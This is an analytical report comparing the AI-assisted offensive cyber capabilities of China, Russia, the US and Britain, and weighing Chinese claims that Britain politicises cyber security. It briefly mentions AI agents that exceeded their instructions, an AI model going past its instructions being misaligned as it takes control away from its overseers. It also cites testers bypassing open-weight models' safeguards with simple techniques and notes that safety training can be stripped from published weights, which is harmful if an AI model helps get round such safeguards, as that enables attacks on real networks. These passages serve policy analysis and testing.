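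Any ranking is rough. Jamie Collier of Google's threat intelligence group said that hostile states have such different goals that it is difficult to compare them side by side, as Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Faces a Cyber ‘Perfect Storm’* reports. It helps to break capability into parts:

| | China | Russia | United States | Britain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI models | About half a year behind | No leading model of its own | Leads | Early access to American models |
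| Computing power | Distant second | Small | Leads | Small |
| Skilled operators | Probably the most | Experienced, busy with Ukraine | Thousands | Fewer, but skilled |
| Contractors | Large commercial market | Contractors and criminals | Large defence industry | Smaller industry |
| Undisclosed vulnerabilities | Companies must report them to the state | Research and brokers | Research and purchases | Research and purchases |
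| Known footholds | American infrastructure, telecoms worldwide | Ukrainian and Polish power grids | Mostly secret | Mostly secret |

### How far behind Chinese models are

Chinese companies make the strongest open-weight models, so tests of these models give the best public measure of China's AI capabilities. Testers usually express the gap between Chinese and American models in months, by finding an older American model with about the same score and counting the time between the two release dates.

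Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), the government body that tests AI models, used this method to place GLM-5.2 four to seven months behind the frontier. The Chinese company Zhipu, known abroad as Z.ai, released the model in June 2026. The lower figure comes from short hacking tasks and the higher one from simulated attacks on whole networks, according to AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* The gap was six to ten months for most of 2025.

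Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, published by the research group Epoch AI, puts Zhipu's next model, GLM-5.3, six to seven months behind in hacking. Epoch AI estimates that the best open-weight models since January 2026 have lagged by an average of four months in general ability. Chinese models may therefore be relatively weak at hacking, though a difference of two or three months is small for measurements this rough.

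American models are ahead in government tests. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), AISI's American counterpart, judged that GLM-5.2 was probably the best open-weight model for hacking when it was released, but "significantly less capable" than the strongest closed American models. In July the two institutes jointly tested Kimi K3, from another Chinese company, Moonshot AI. They gave it a simulated company network called The Last Ones, where a full attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, while the best American models reached step 28.5, according to the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). Kimi K3 finished the attack in one of ten attempts, and the two best American models finished it in six and seven.

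The gap was wider on the hardest part of the work. The institutes also used ExploitBench, a set of 41 real flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs web programs. The aim is to turn each flaw into a working attack, ideally one that lets the attacker run any program on the victim's machine. The best American models did this for an average of 20 flaws, and Kimi K3 did it for none.

GLM-5.3, released in August, narrowed the gap. On CyberGym, a test of reasoning about vulnerabilities, it scored 84.5%, just above the 83.8% of Anthropic's Mythos 5, according to ChinaTechNews' *Chinese AI Giant Zhipu Unveils GLM-5.3* (2026). It scored 54.4% on ExploitBench, where the two institutes had measured 24% for GLM-5.2. Zhipu announced these results itself, but Japan's AI safety institute also found improvement. In October, it found that the model's ability to write attack code was more than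 double its predecessor's, according to 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026).

A model that scores well at finding flaws may not be able to carry out a whole attack. The security company Irregular gave GLM-5.3 thirteen multi-stage attack scenarios. It completed three at least once, the best result Irregular had recorded for an open model, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026). Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that OpenAI's model averaged a 59% success rate on a benchmark of full attack workflows, up from 27% for GPT-5.6 Sol. If both tests used the same scenarios, GLM-5.3's average was at most 23%, lower than the older American model's.

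These tests have limited bearing on what the Chinese state can do. Its hackers don't have to use Chinese models, and the group behind Anthropic's 2025 case used Claude. Chinese companies may also have stronger models that they haven't released, as American companies do. The software around the model also matters a great deal. The American defence contractor Booz Allen ranked American and Chinese models as attackers in *The Offensive Frontier* (2026), but wrote that risk increasingly has to be judged for the whole system, including the tools and the program that directs the model. The Next Web reported in *A cheap piece of software erased Booz Allen’s own AI threat ranking* that a cheap piece of such software was enough to erase the ranking. Booz Allen sells to the American military and argues for more spending on offence, so it has an interest in presenting the race as close, but the spread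 of ARTEX supports its point about software.

### Why open weights matter

A closed model runs on its developer's own servers, so the developer can refuse a hacker's requests. OpenAI reports that in tests that try to trick its models into giving forbidden hacking help, GPT-6 Astra refuses 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. About one attempt in twelve still gets through, but a hacker who keeps trying is more likely to attract attention, and OpenAI applies stricter limits to accounts it considers risky.

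None of this works once a developer has published a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, because no company can then watch or cut off the user. Before release, the developer can train the model to refuse harmful requests, but a user with the weights can often reverse that training easily. The developer also can't recall the model if it turns out to be dangerous.

Chinese developers have so far put few obstacles in the way of using their models for hacking. GLM-5.2 refused none of the offensive hacking tasks that the non-profit SaferAI set it, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. DeepSeek's V4-Pro occasionally refused AISI's tasks, so the testers asked again. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reports that Anthropic's researchers got past GLM-5.3's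 safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time with simple techniques, all of which failed against Claude. Anthropic competes with Zhipu and chose the techniques, so the comparison with Claude deserves some suspicion. The finding about GLM-5.3 is easier to believe because the other testers found much the same in earlier Chinese models.

For a Chinese intelligence agency, the main benefits of open weights are secrecy and a supply of models that no American company can cut off. But Russia, Iran and North Korea can download the same files, so a good open-weight model does little to put China ahead of Britain's other adversaries and may even narrow the gap between them. Any advantage China has over Russia in models must come from what it doesn't share, such as early access to new models or help from the engineers who built them.

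Hackers can also use closed commercial models through middlemen who resell access without authorisation. In November the NCSC wrote that attackers were combining hacking frameworks with "cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers", according to *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026). A developer who sees only the reseller's account will find it harder to identify the hacker behind it.

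### Computing power

The United States has far more computing power for AI than any other country. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025) found that the United States had about 75% of the capacity in its dataset and China about 15%. The data covered only a fraction of the world's AI supercomputers and are now more than a year old, but the ranking is not in serious doubt. Britain and Russia are far behind.

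This advantage matters mostly for training models, because running them is cheap. AISI estimated that 100 million tokens of work on a simulated network cost about $85 with Anthropic's Opus 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. In one of Vapor Panda's intrusions, the planning agents read about 1.4 billion tokens, which at those rates would cost roughly $1,200, $640 or $17. The actual cost would depend on the mix of tokens read and written, but even the highest figure is trivial for an intelligence agency.

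A shortage of chips would do little to stop China or Russia from using AI in ordinary intrusions. It could matter more when they search thousands of programs for new flaws, because more computing power allows more attempts. It also slows the training of the next model, which is one reason to expect the American lead to continue.

### Operators and contractors

China probably has the most hackers. Christopher Wray, then director of the FBI, told Congress in 2023 that Chinese hackers would outnumber the bureau's cyber staff by at least 50 to 1 even if all those staff worked only on China. Wray was requesting funding, and his comparison left out the American military and intelligence agencies. US Cyber Command's main force has about 6,000 people, and Britain's National Cyber Force planned to reach about 3,000 by 2030. Nobody outside the Chinese government knows exactly how many hackers China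 has.

AI may make these numbers less important. One person directed much of Vapor Panda's campaign against more than 200 organisations, and a smaller service could do the same. RAND's *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* argues that beginners benefit too.

Skill still matters for staying hidden. The NCSC says the current frameworks are noisy and easy to detect, although it warns that future versions may be stealthier. Chinese groups are often good at avoiding detection. Collier described their activity as quieter and more persistent than Russia's, and said they have moved towards routers and other equipment at the edge of a network, where fewer defenders look. An experienced operator can let agents do the searching, then continue by hand when stealth becomes important.

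China also has a large private market for hacking. In February 2024 somebody leaked files from the contractor i-Soon, whose staff had broken into foreign governments' systems for Chinese police and intelligence customers. According to Lee, a group that the FBI calls QTFY worked for a company in Nanjing whose clients included the Ministry of State Security and the Chinese military. The group built a scanning platform called QScan, which spread its work over many computers, and a relay that disguised where the traffic came from. It broke into American energy laboratories and the National Institutes of Health in September 2024. In June 2026 it scanned an American election system without success. The US Justice Department seized the web domains behind both tools in August.

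QScan is years older than AI agents that can do such work. Contractors with a system like this already have target lists and paying customers, so they can add agents quickly.

Russia relies more on its intelligence services and on criminals. Britain's National Crime Agency said in 2024 that Russian intelligence had tasked the ransomware gang Evil Corp with operations against NATO countries. America also uses contractors, including Booz Allen, so China differs from the West less in using private companies than in how many it uses and how freely they choose targets.

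### Undisclosed vulnerabilities

A vulnerability is most valuable to an attacker before the software's maker knows about it, because no patch exists. China has an unusual legal advantage because, under rules in force since September 2021, companies that provide network products in China must report a vulnerability to the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology within 48 hours of learning about it. The rules also forbid passing unpublished flaws to foreign organisations or individuals other than the product's maker.

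Companies usually need more than 48 hours to write and distribute a patch, so a Chinese ministry has a description of the flaw before most users can fix it. *Sleight of Hand* (2023), an Atlantic Council study by Cary and Del Rosso, traced how the ministry shares reports with other bodies, including one connected to the Ministry of State Security. Microsoft suggested in 2022 that the rules had probably contributed to Chinese groups' growing use of unknown flaws. Neither finding proves that a particular report was used in an attack, and defenders also benefit when a government hears of flaws early.

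AI makes this arrangement more useful because attackers who can write exploits faster can do more with even a two-week wait for a patch. AI also helps find more flaws. Zhipu and its partners said that GLM-5.3 had found 2,436 vulnerabilities in 269 software projects, some about 40 years old, according to SC Media's *Chinese AI model GLM-5.3 shows advanced bug-finding capabilities* (2026). The partners included Tsinghua University and large Chinese security companies such as Qi An Xin and Venustech. Some of the flaws were in Windows, macOS and Android, according to ChinaTechNews. SC Media does not report whom Zhipu told about the flaws, or in what order.

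Western defenders found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software with Claude Mythos Preview, according to Fasano and colleagues. The two totals aren't comparable, because the teams searched different programs and may have counted differently. But no government can use a flaw that defenders have found and fixed, so the same technology also reduces China's stock of usable flaws.

The United States and Britain also keep some flaws secret. Both have published the procedures officials use to decide whether to tell the manufacturer about a flaw or keep it for intelligence work. These procedures cover flaws the government has found or bought, whereas the Chinese rules give the government flaws that other people have discovered. Governments can also lose control of secret flaws. Hackers stole a tool for attacking Windows from the National Security Agency (NSA), and in 2017 North Korean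 hackers used it in the WannaCry attack, which disrupted British hospitals. In 2025 a former manager at an American defence contractor pleaded guilty to selling at least eight exploit components to a Russian broker.

### Existing footholds

Existing access to networks is perhaps the most important part of being "positioned", because an attacker who has it doesn't have to break in again. The best public evidence of such access by China concerns the United States. In February 2024 American agencies, joined by the NCSC and other allied agencies, said that a Chinese group called Volt Typhoon had entered American energy, water and transport networks and had kept access to some victims for at least five years. Many of the victims held little worth spying on, so the agencies concluded that the group was preparing for sabotage in a crisis.

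Chinese authorities rejected the accusation and said that American agencies had invented Volt Typhoon. The Wall Street Journal reported in 2025 that American officials took remarks by Chinese diplomats at a meeting in Geneva as an indirect admission. That is the accusers' interpretation, but several governments signed detailed technical advisories about the group.

The evidence for Britain is thinner. When 13 countries accused three Chinese companies of a worldwide campaign in August 2025, the NCSC said it had observed a cluster of the activity in Britain. That campaign overlapped with Salt Typhoon, whose known aim is spying on communications. Hackers could later use the same access for sabotage, but a power station's controls would be hard to reach through a telephone network.

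Russia has the stronger record of actual attacks. Its hackers cut power to about 225,000 Ukrainian customers in 2015, and Britain blames the FSB for the attempt on Poland's grid in 2025. But Martin Riley of the British security company Bridewell told Infosecurity Magazine in April that direct Russian state targeting of British infrastructure was "not what we are seeing in volume right now". Bridewell mainly sees attacks on its own customers, and the NCSC would see more.

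AI could make old footholds in computer systems more useful. RAND's researchers watched one AI model build on another model's progress in breaking into a system, which saved time and money. Countries that have spent years collecting partial access, of which China appears to have the most, could use agents to find out where each piece leads.

Together, these comparisons make it plausible that China is the best equipped of the states hostile to Britain. Its lead over Russia is clearest in computing power, contractors and the supply of vulnerabilities. That lead is weakest in proven ability to shut down infrastructure, the threat most people probably imagined when they heard Horne's warning.

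### The Zero Energy test

The strongest published demonstration of AI hacking involves American models and a British laboratory. On 1 December 2026, AISI reported in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* that these two OpenAI models had solved its hardest simulated network in every run that finished. The network, Zero Energy, imitates the office systems of a fictional company that produces sensitive commercial research. AISI spent five months building it with the security company SpecterOps, and the NCSC reviewed the design.

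Earlier networks of this kind, such as The Last Ones, contained a route deliberately planted for the model to find. No model had completed The Last Ones until Claude Mythos Preview did in April. Zero Energy has stronger security and no planted route, so a model has to discover a combination of weaknesses that the designers didn't know about. AISI said the models formed hypotheses, ran experiments, and built or repaired their own tools, behaviour it had not seen before in its networks.

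The results were as follows, according to Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*:

| Model | Completed runs solved | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |

The fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. A twelfth run of GPT-6 Astra ended early because of an infrastructure fault. Luck is unlikely to explain much of a record of twelve successes out of twelve. If the runs were independent, a model that succeeded less than about 78% of the time would have had under a 5% chance of succeeding in all twelve. Henry de Zoete, AISI's chief executive, wrote, "We expected this range to hold for a lot longer".

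The conditions favoured the models. The network had no defenders, cloud systems or real users, and it was smaller than most company networks. A setup error also gave the models extra internal access, though no passwords. The test therefore can't show whether the models would have avoided detection in a real company. AISI still calls its findings "a floor, not a ceiling".

Because the safeguards were off, the result is a poor guide to what a Chinese hacker could do with an ordinary OpenAI account. It better reflects what a government could do if the company gave it an unrestricted version. AISI had such a version of GPT-6.2 Astra for testing from 10 to 13 November, before the public release, which illustrates how much better Britain's access to leading models is than China's.

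The NCSC responded the same day with Haigh's warning, in which Haigh called the result "a significant step up in cyber capability", according to KBY Technologies. The agency said the test "should not be read as proof" that AI could reliably break into any well-defended organisation. But it said it was "possible – perhaps likely" that the newest models could compromise some British company networks, especially those that fall short of its basic standards, though it expected such attacks to be detectable. It advised organisations to take unnecessary systems off the internet, patch the rest within hours, and treat any risk analysis from 2025 or earlier as probably out of date.

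The forecast most relevant to the dispute with China is that open-weight models will reach comparable ability during 2027, which the NCSC bases on AISI's estimate that they are four to six months behind. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in mid-November 2026, so a four-month lag would mean March 2027, and Barry's estimate of six to seven months would mean May or June. AISI cautions that past gaps don't predict whether open models will match the most recent jumps in ability. Even a lag of fourteen months, double Barry's upper estimate, would mean January 2028, which is within the two years that the NCSC's press release allowed for its November forecasts.

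AISI expects to test other companies' models on Zero Energy. A Chinese model's result on that test would be much better evidence for the "best positioned" claim than anything Horne offered in November, at least regarding models.

### Western programmes and Chinese accusations

Xiao's countercharge has three main kinds of support, and the evidence for them varies.

The Financial Times report of June 2026 on Anthropic's work for the NSA is the most relevant to AI. According to Guo and Li's summary, Anthropic had placed engineers inside the agency, and a person close to the situation said Mythos would be useful for getting into the networks of countries such as China or Iran. The unnamed source described plans and usefulness, not a particular break-in. This evidence is similar to that for Chinese intentions, except that it comes from someone apparently close to the work and is more specific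 about the tool.

The British government has publicly announced its own offensive hacking programme. The National Cyber Force, created in 2020, combines staff from GCHQ, the Ministry of Defence and the foreign intelligence service MI6. In *Responsible Cyber Power in Practice* (2023), the force said that it carries out operations every day and described them as accountable, precise and calibrated. The NCSC, which warns the public about Chinese hacking, is part of GCHQ, as are some of Britain's hackers. These public statements are strong evidence that Britain hacks other countries' systems. They aren't evidence that it uses AI to do so, though it would be surprising if the force ignored a tool that the government considers so powerful.

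Chinese authorities have also accused the United States of specific attacks. In September 2022 China's National Computer Virus Emergency Response Center and the security company Qihoo 360 said the NSA had broken into Northwestern Polytechnical University, which does military research. They listed 41 hacking tools, linked some to NSA tools that had leaked years earlier, and said nearly all the activity took place during American working hours. In April 2025 police in Harbin named three alleged NSA employees whom they blamed for attacks on the Asian Winter Games. In October 2025 the Ministry of State Security accused the NSA of attacking the centre that keeps China's standard time.

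The university case is the best documented of these. Working hours are weak evidence, as they are for Vapor Panda. The match with leaked tools is better evidence, although anyone could have copied the tools after the leak. Outsiders can do little with the names of suspects without the evidence that led to them. Western governments have published similar lists of names and tools in their cases against China, usually in indictments.

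The NSA's own documents are more convincing. In March 2014 The New York Times and Der Spiegel published material leaked by Edward Snowden, a former NSA contractor, that described how the agency had broken into the servers of the Chinese company Huawei. There is no reasonable doubt that the United States hacks Chinese targets. But the Huawei, university and time-centre cases involve ordinary hacking, so they support Xiao's general complaint about the West better than his claim about AI.

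His claim is mostly right about AI capability. American companies have the best models, and at least one has reportedly helped an intelligence agency use its model for cyber attacks. But the public record contains more Chinese AI-assisted intrusions than American ones, partly because Western companies publish most of the reports and have less reason to look for American spies or expose them. The record therefore can't show which side uses AI more.

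### Truth and fairness

American superiority would refute Horne only if he had ranked China above every other state. It does not affect whether China is better placed than Russia or Iran. Knowing that the NSA has a better model than the likely attackers does not help a British water company decide whom to defend against.

Western AI capability affects how much damage those attackers can do. If British defenders can use the strongest models several months before comparable open-weight models appear, those who act in time can find and fix some weaknesses first.

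Britain's position is harder to defend as fair, because Horne described Chinese intent to use AI against infrastructure as a threat without mentioning that Britain and the United States also prepare to attack other countries' systems. British officials could answer that they attack under legal supervision and limit the harm. That distinction is reasonable if true, but outsiders can't check most operations. The American record also complicates this answer, since the Stuxnet program, which journalists and researchers widely attribute to the United States and Israel, destroyed centrifuges at an Iranian nuclear plant around 2010.

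Horne was speaking to British companies about their defences, so he didn't have to list his own side's abilities. But he could have said that China was the best positioned "of the states that threaten Britain", which would have been more accurate and would have made Xiao's comparison with the West largely irrelevant.

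## Whether Britain is politicising cyber security to hold back Chinese AI

Mao said that Britain has long politicised cyber security and now does so to suppress Chinese AI. Britain's earlier accusations of hacking and spying are the best evidence for judging the first claim. The second depends on what Britain has done about Chinese models, research and investment.

Every public accusation of hacking is political in a mild sense, because ministers decide whether and when to announce what their analysts found, and which penalty to attach. It would be far more serious if officials had invented or exaggerated the findings. Chinese spokespersons usually make this more serious allegation, calling the accusations fabricated.

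### The APT31 sanctions of March 2024

On 25 March 2024 Britain blamed hackers affiliated with the Chinese state for two operations. One was a break-in at the Electoral Commission, the independent body that oversees British elections, between late 2021 and October 2022. The other was an attempt by the group APT31 in 2021 to scout out members of Parliament, most of them prominent critics of China. Parliament's security team noticed the scouting and confirmed that the hackers did not get into any accounts, according to the UK government's *UK holds China state-affiliated organisations and individuals responsible for malicious cyber activity*.

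Britain summoned a senior Chinese diplomat and imposed sanctions on a company in Wuhan and two alleged members of APT31. The United States sanctioned the same company and people that day. It also charged seven Chinese nationals over a 14-year campaign involving more than 10,000 emails, as James and Graham reported for the news agency AFP.

The British statement contained names and probability terms but no technical traces, so the American charges were more informative. The statement's probability terms were also inconsistent. Near the top, the NCSC considered it "almost certain" that APT31 did the scouting, but in the notes further down, it was only "highly likely", one step lower on the yardstick. This was probably a drafting slip, but the more certain wording was the more prominent, as it was in the NCSC's press release of November 2026. China's complaint about British language therefore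 has some basis.

Lin Jian, a foreign ministry spokesperson, called the sanctions "pure political manoeuvring". Lin also said that China had already given Britain a technical response on APT31, that the British evidence was insufficient, and that Britain had not replied, according to Business Day's *China scolds US and UK about ‘slanderous’ hacking allegations* (2024). If Britain ignored a technical rebuttal, China has a fair grievance, but neither government appears to have published the exchange, so outsiders cannot tell whether Britain did.

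The Chinese embassy in London was less specific. It said China had "no interest or need to meddle" in British affairs and told Britain to stop its "self-staged, anti-China farces", as quoted in JURIST's *UK holds China state-affiliated organizations responsible for cyber campaigns targeting democratic institutions* (2024).

### The contractors named in 2025

The August 2025 advisory, in which agencies from 13 countries named three Chinese companies, gave outsiders much more to check. The agencies published technical details of the hackers' methods and signs that a victim could look for. They said the campaign had targeted government, telecommunications, transport, hotel and military networks since at least 2021, and that the stolen data could let Chinese intelligence track people's movements and communications. According to the NCSC's *UK and allies expose China-based technology companies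 for enabling global cyber campaign*, the hackers had mostly used known flaws, and prompt patching would have stopped those attacks.

Britain announced no sanctions with the advisory, and the signatories included Germany, Italy, Japan and Spain, which trade heavily with China and have little reason to join a British dispute. Both facts make a British political motive less likely.

On 9 December 2025 Britain imposed sanctions on i-Soon and Integrity Technology Group. It accused i-Soon of targeting more than 80 government and private computer systems around the world, and Integrity of supplying access to its network of hijacked devices. According to the official UK government notice (2025), this access helped hackers target British public-sector systems. The foreign secretary, Yvette Cooper, said those responsible operated "with little regard for who or what they target", according to Arab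 News' *Beijing protests ‘political’ UK sanctions on Chinese cyber firms*.

The notice gives conclusions without proof, but the case against i-Soon is one of the easiest to check independently because the company's leaked files had been public for almost two years and journalists and researchers had studied them. The NCSC also made the broader judgement that China's private hacking industry "almost certainly" supports state-linked operations. This is easier to establish than that Beijing ordered any particular attack.

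Guo Jiakun's reply for China included an accusation as well as a denial. According to the Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson’s Remarks on the UK’s Sanctions on Two China-based Companies* (2025), Guo said that American hackers had used Britain as one of their "springboards" to attack China's national time centre, that China had given Britain information about this, and that Britain should explain its role. A springboard is a computer through which an attacker sends traffic to disguise where it comes from. Hackers can rent or hijack one in almost any country, so a British server in the attack would not show that the British government took part. Still, the charge concerns a specific event, and Britain could have said publicly what it made of the Chinese information.

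### The spying allegations

China has also denied accusations of espionage that have little or nothing to do with hacking contractors. On 16 October 2025, Lin Jian rejected the allegation that Chinese state hackers had got into classified British government systems, and urged "relevant people in the UK" to stop their "vilification and political manipulation". The allegation came from press reports and from Dominic Cummings, once chief adviser to Boris Johnson as prime minister, although Bosire's *China denies allegations of hacking UK government systems* attributes it to the British authorities. The British government denied that anyone had compromised the systems it uses for its most sensitive information. Because both governments denied the story, it is a poor example of the British government politicising cyber security.

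A month later MI5 warned members of both houses of Parliament that Chinese agents posing as headhunters were trying to collect information from them. The alert identified two recruiters' online profiles. Mao replied that it was time to stop "those phantom allegations" and that China had no interest in the "so-called 'intelligence'" of Parliament, according to TRT World's *China slams UK over 'phantom allegations' after MI5 claims* (2025).

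MI5 went further on 30 September 2026, in the first alert it had independently released to the public. It said the China General Technology Research Institute funded academic research mainly to improve the spying abilities of China's Ministry of State Security. It also said more than 100 academics based in Britain had contributed to the institute's projects, including work on AI, cyber security and steganography (hiding information inside messages or objects). MI5 thought many had done so in good faith, but anyone who continued would risk prosecution under the National Security Act, according to AsiaOne's *UK accuses China of using academics to spy on AI* (2026). The embassy called the claims "imaginary and purely fabricated" and made a formal protest.

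### Denials that do not vary with the evidence

The Chinese replies differ much less than the evidence does:

| Accusation | What the accusers made public | China's description |
|---|---|---|
| APT31, March 2024 | Names and probability terms from Britain, criminal charges from the United States | "Pure political manoeuvring" |
| Contractors, August and December 2025 | Technical details in August, names and conclusions in December | "Political manipulation" |
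| Classified systems, October 2025 | Almost nothing that outsiders could check | "Vilification and political manipulation" |
| Approaches to Parliament, November 2025 | Two online profiles | "Phantom allegations" |
| University research, September 2026 | The funder's name, the topics and the number of academics | "Purely fabricated" |
| AI forecast, November 2026 | A probability term and general reasoning | Speculation and a smear |

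If China would deny a true accusation as readily as a false one, its denial is almost no evidence of innocence or guilt. Only the specific parts of its replies, such as Lin's technical response and Guo's claim about British servers, could change a neutral observer's view, and only if China published the details.

Britain does not accuse China at random, so an accusation is some evidence that British analysts believe it. But when Britain publishes no details, that belief is the only evidence outsiders have, and they have no good way to count the analysts' mistakes.

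Mao's claim that Britain has long politicised the subject is true in the mild sense. Britain timed the APT31 sanctions to match the American ones, and it announced them about 17 months after the break-in at the Electoral Commission ended, which is longer than analysts need just to write up a finding. But nothing in these cases suggests that Britain invented an attack, and the best documented case, i-Soon, supports Britain's account rather well.

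The timing is also evidence against AI as the underlying motive. Britain publicly linked Chinese hackers to the Ministry of State Security in 2021, after attacks on Microsoft's Exchange email software. It sanctioned the alleged APT31 members ten months before DeepSeek's R1 model made Chinese AI famous in the West. Mao's image of new wine in an old bottle is consistent with this history. But if Britain made similar accusations before it had any reason to fear Chinese AI, that fear isn't needed to explain the latest one.

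### Chinese AI in British government offices

Britain has been slower than several other countries to restrict Chinese AI in its own offices, where a government trying to suppress it could most easily start. When DeepSeek's chatbot became popular in early 2025, Italy blocked it and Australia and Taiwan barred it from government devices. Britain warned users about the risks to their data but did not ban the app, according to Claims Journal's *UK Warns DeepSeek Users of Data Risks But Won’t Ban It Yet* (2025), which linked this caution to the government's wish to reset relations with China. Officials called public use of the app a "personal choice", according to the headline of LBC's *DeepSeek usage a ‘personal choice’ for public, Government says*.

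In February 2025, a member of Parliament asked whether Australia's ban would change British policy. The minister Abena Oppong-Asare announced no ban and pointed to existing rules that let officials process government information only with AI tools that have passed security checks (Parallel Parliament, *Government Departments*, 2025).

The Department for Work and Pensions was stricter. In May 2025 it lifted its ban on tools such as ChatGPT but told staff that they "must not attempt to access DeepSeek AI". It appeared to be the first department to forbid DeepSeek by name, according to *DWP reverses ban on ChatGPT and other generative AI tools* (Trendall, 2025). When asked about this, the department said only that it was restricting some capabilities to ensure safe use. It clearly treated a Chinese AI product worse than its American rivals, but it holds sensitive records on more than 20 million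 people and has good reason to worry about where that data goes.

The general rule was still formally neutral in June 2026. When asked in Parliament whether staff at the culture department could use ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude, DeepSeek and Grok, the minister Ian Murray said of all five that staff could use them only if the department had approved them. It had approved only Google's Gemini, according to Parallel Parliament's *Department for Culture, Media and Sport* (2026). A neutral rule can therefore still result in only American products being approved, and a Chinese company might reasonably doubt that it would ever pass the checks.

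The most recent statement came on 2 December 2026, a month after Mao's remarks, when the Foreign Office told the Conservative MP Ben Spencer that it did not make Chinese open-weight generative models available to staff "on our cloud platforms". Spencer had asked whether the department used any such model at all, so the answer, in UK Parliament's *China* (2026), is narrower than his question. It describes current practice and doesn't announce a ban.

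None of these rules stops a British company or private citizen from using a Chinese model. Government offices are a small part of the market, so the rules have cost Chinese developers little money. The damage to their reputation may be greater, because a bank that hears a ministry will not use DeepSeek may avoid it too.

### Contracts, research and investment

Britain has wider powers it could use against Chinese AI, and is acquiring more. In June 2026 the Treasury announced a drive to use public spending to strengthen national security and economic resilience (HM Treasury's *Government procurement to prioritise national security* (2026)). Officials could use this policy to reject a Chinese supplier, but its stated aim is general.

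In October the government proposed a clause in its Cyber Security and Resilience Bill that would let it inspect AI companies anywhere in the world and test their systems. *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* (Smith, 2026) describes the discretion as very broad. The clause would cover DeepSeek and Zhipu, but it would probably affect American companies more, since they have the most capable models and more business in Britain to lose. The government's stated worries also point to American companies. In September the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, told Parliament about AI agents that had exceeded their instructions, and the examples came from OpenAI, Anthropic and Britain's AI Security Institute (Narayan, 2026, *Artificial intelligence update*).

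MI5's alert about university research is the British measure that best fits Mao's charge. It lists AI among the subjects, and the security minister, Dan Jarvis, wrote to the head of every British university to make sure that staff ended any relationship with the Chinese institute. If MI5 is right about the institute, British academics will stop helping a spy agency, but if MI5 is wrong, Britain has cut off a legitimate source of research money and threatened people with prosecution for taking it. MI5 published its conclusion but not how it reached it. Cautious academics may also avoid Chinese partners with no link to the institute, which would slow some ordinary AI research in both countries. But the alert concerns a single funder, and China's leading AI companies depend little on British academics.

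Investment screening works in a similar way. Since January 2022, buyers from any country have had to notify the British government before acquiring a large stake in a company in certain sensitive fields, including AI. In July 2022, ministers used the same law to stop the University of Manchester from licensing vision-sensing technology to a Chinese company. The government can use the law to block Chinese access to British technology, but not to control what Chinese developers build in China.

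Export controls can do more harm, because Chinese developers need foreign chips and chip designs. The Financial Times reported in December 2022 that Arm, the British chip designer, would not sell its most advanced designs to Alibaba because it expected both Britain and the United States to refuse a licence. This is perhaps the best example of British policy holding back Chinese computing, but it resulted from licensing rules and happened almost four years before the NCSC's forecast.

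### American measures

The United States has acted much more openly against Chinese AI than Britain has, and people can easily attribute its policies to the West as a whole. In September 2026 the NSA, CISA and FBI accused six Chinese companies (DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Zhipu) of industrial-scale distillation, which means training an AI model on the outputs of another to acquire its abilities. Their *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026) says that the companies extracted billions of tokens from American models, partly through a grey market of resellers known as "transfer stations", and that the Chinese government was probably aware of it.

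The agencies described distillation as a threat to "U.S. technological leadership", which is close to the motive Mao attributes to Britain. They advised American companies to detect suspicious accounts, share intelligence, and subtly alter their answers to suspected distillers so that the resulting Chinese models would be worse.

The advisory is unusually detailed, but at least one detail cannot be right. The agencies wrote that DeepSeek used a list of American models between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3. The list includes GPT-5, released in August 2025, and Claude Sonnet 4.5, released that September. DeepSeek had released the original V3 and R1 by January 2025. Its later updates to both might explain why some of the models are listed, but not how DeepSeek could have used models released after mid-2025. The mistake does not refute the general claim, but it shows that a detailed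 list can still be unreliable.

China did not raise this. The Next Web's *China rejects the US distillation advisory as unfounded accusations and smears* reported that Mao credited Chinese AI to self-reliance and told the United States to stop its smears, but addressed none of the allegations about individual companies. It added that distillation is not obviously illegal, and that Chinese open-weight models had undercut American ones on price for two years. So the American agencies were defending an industry as well as warning about a security problem.

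In October, the US Department of Homeland Security published an order, made in late July, that removes DeepSeek from federal civilian systems (TechSpot, *US bans DeepSeek from federal agencies, prompting angry response from China*). The order also covers services that other companies have built with DeepSeek, which will be hard to trace, but it does not restrict private use (Udinmwen, 2026, *DHS orders federal agencies to eliminate DeepSeek from their systems*). Britain has no restriction as broad. Even the United States has not imposed a general ban on Chinese open-weight models, preferring technical defences, limits on government purchases and support for American competitors (Zhou, 2026, *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models*).

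On 20 November the Republican chairs of two committees of the House of Representatives asked for more. They had spent seven months investigating why companies such as Airbnb and DoorDash use Chinese open-weight models, and found that the models were cheap, easy to adapt and nearly as good as the best American ones. The chairs compared the Chinese models with the equipment from the Chinese telecommunications company Huawei that Congress spent $5 billion to remove from American networks. They also warned that anyone could remove the safeguards from Zhipu's latest model with a few thousand dollars of computing (House Homeland Security Committee (2026)).

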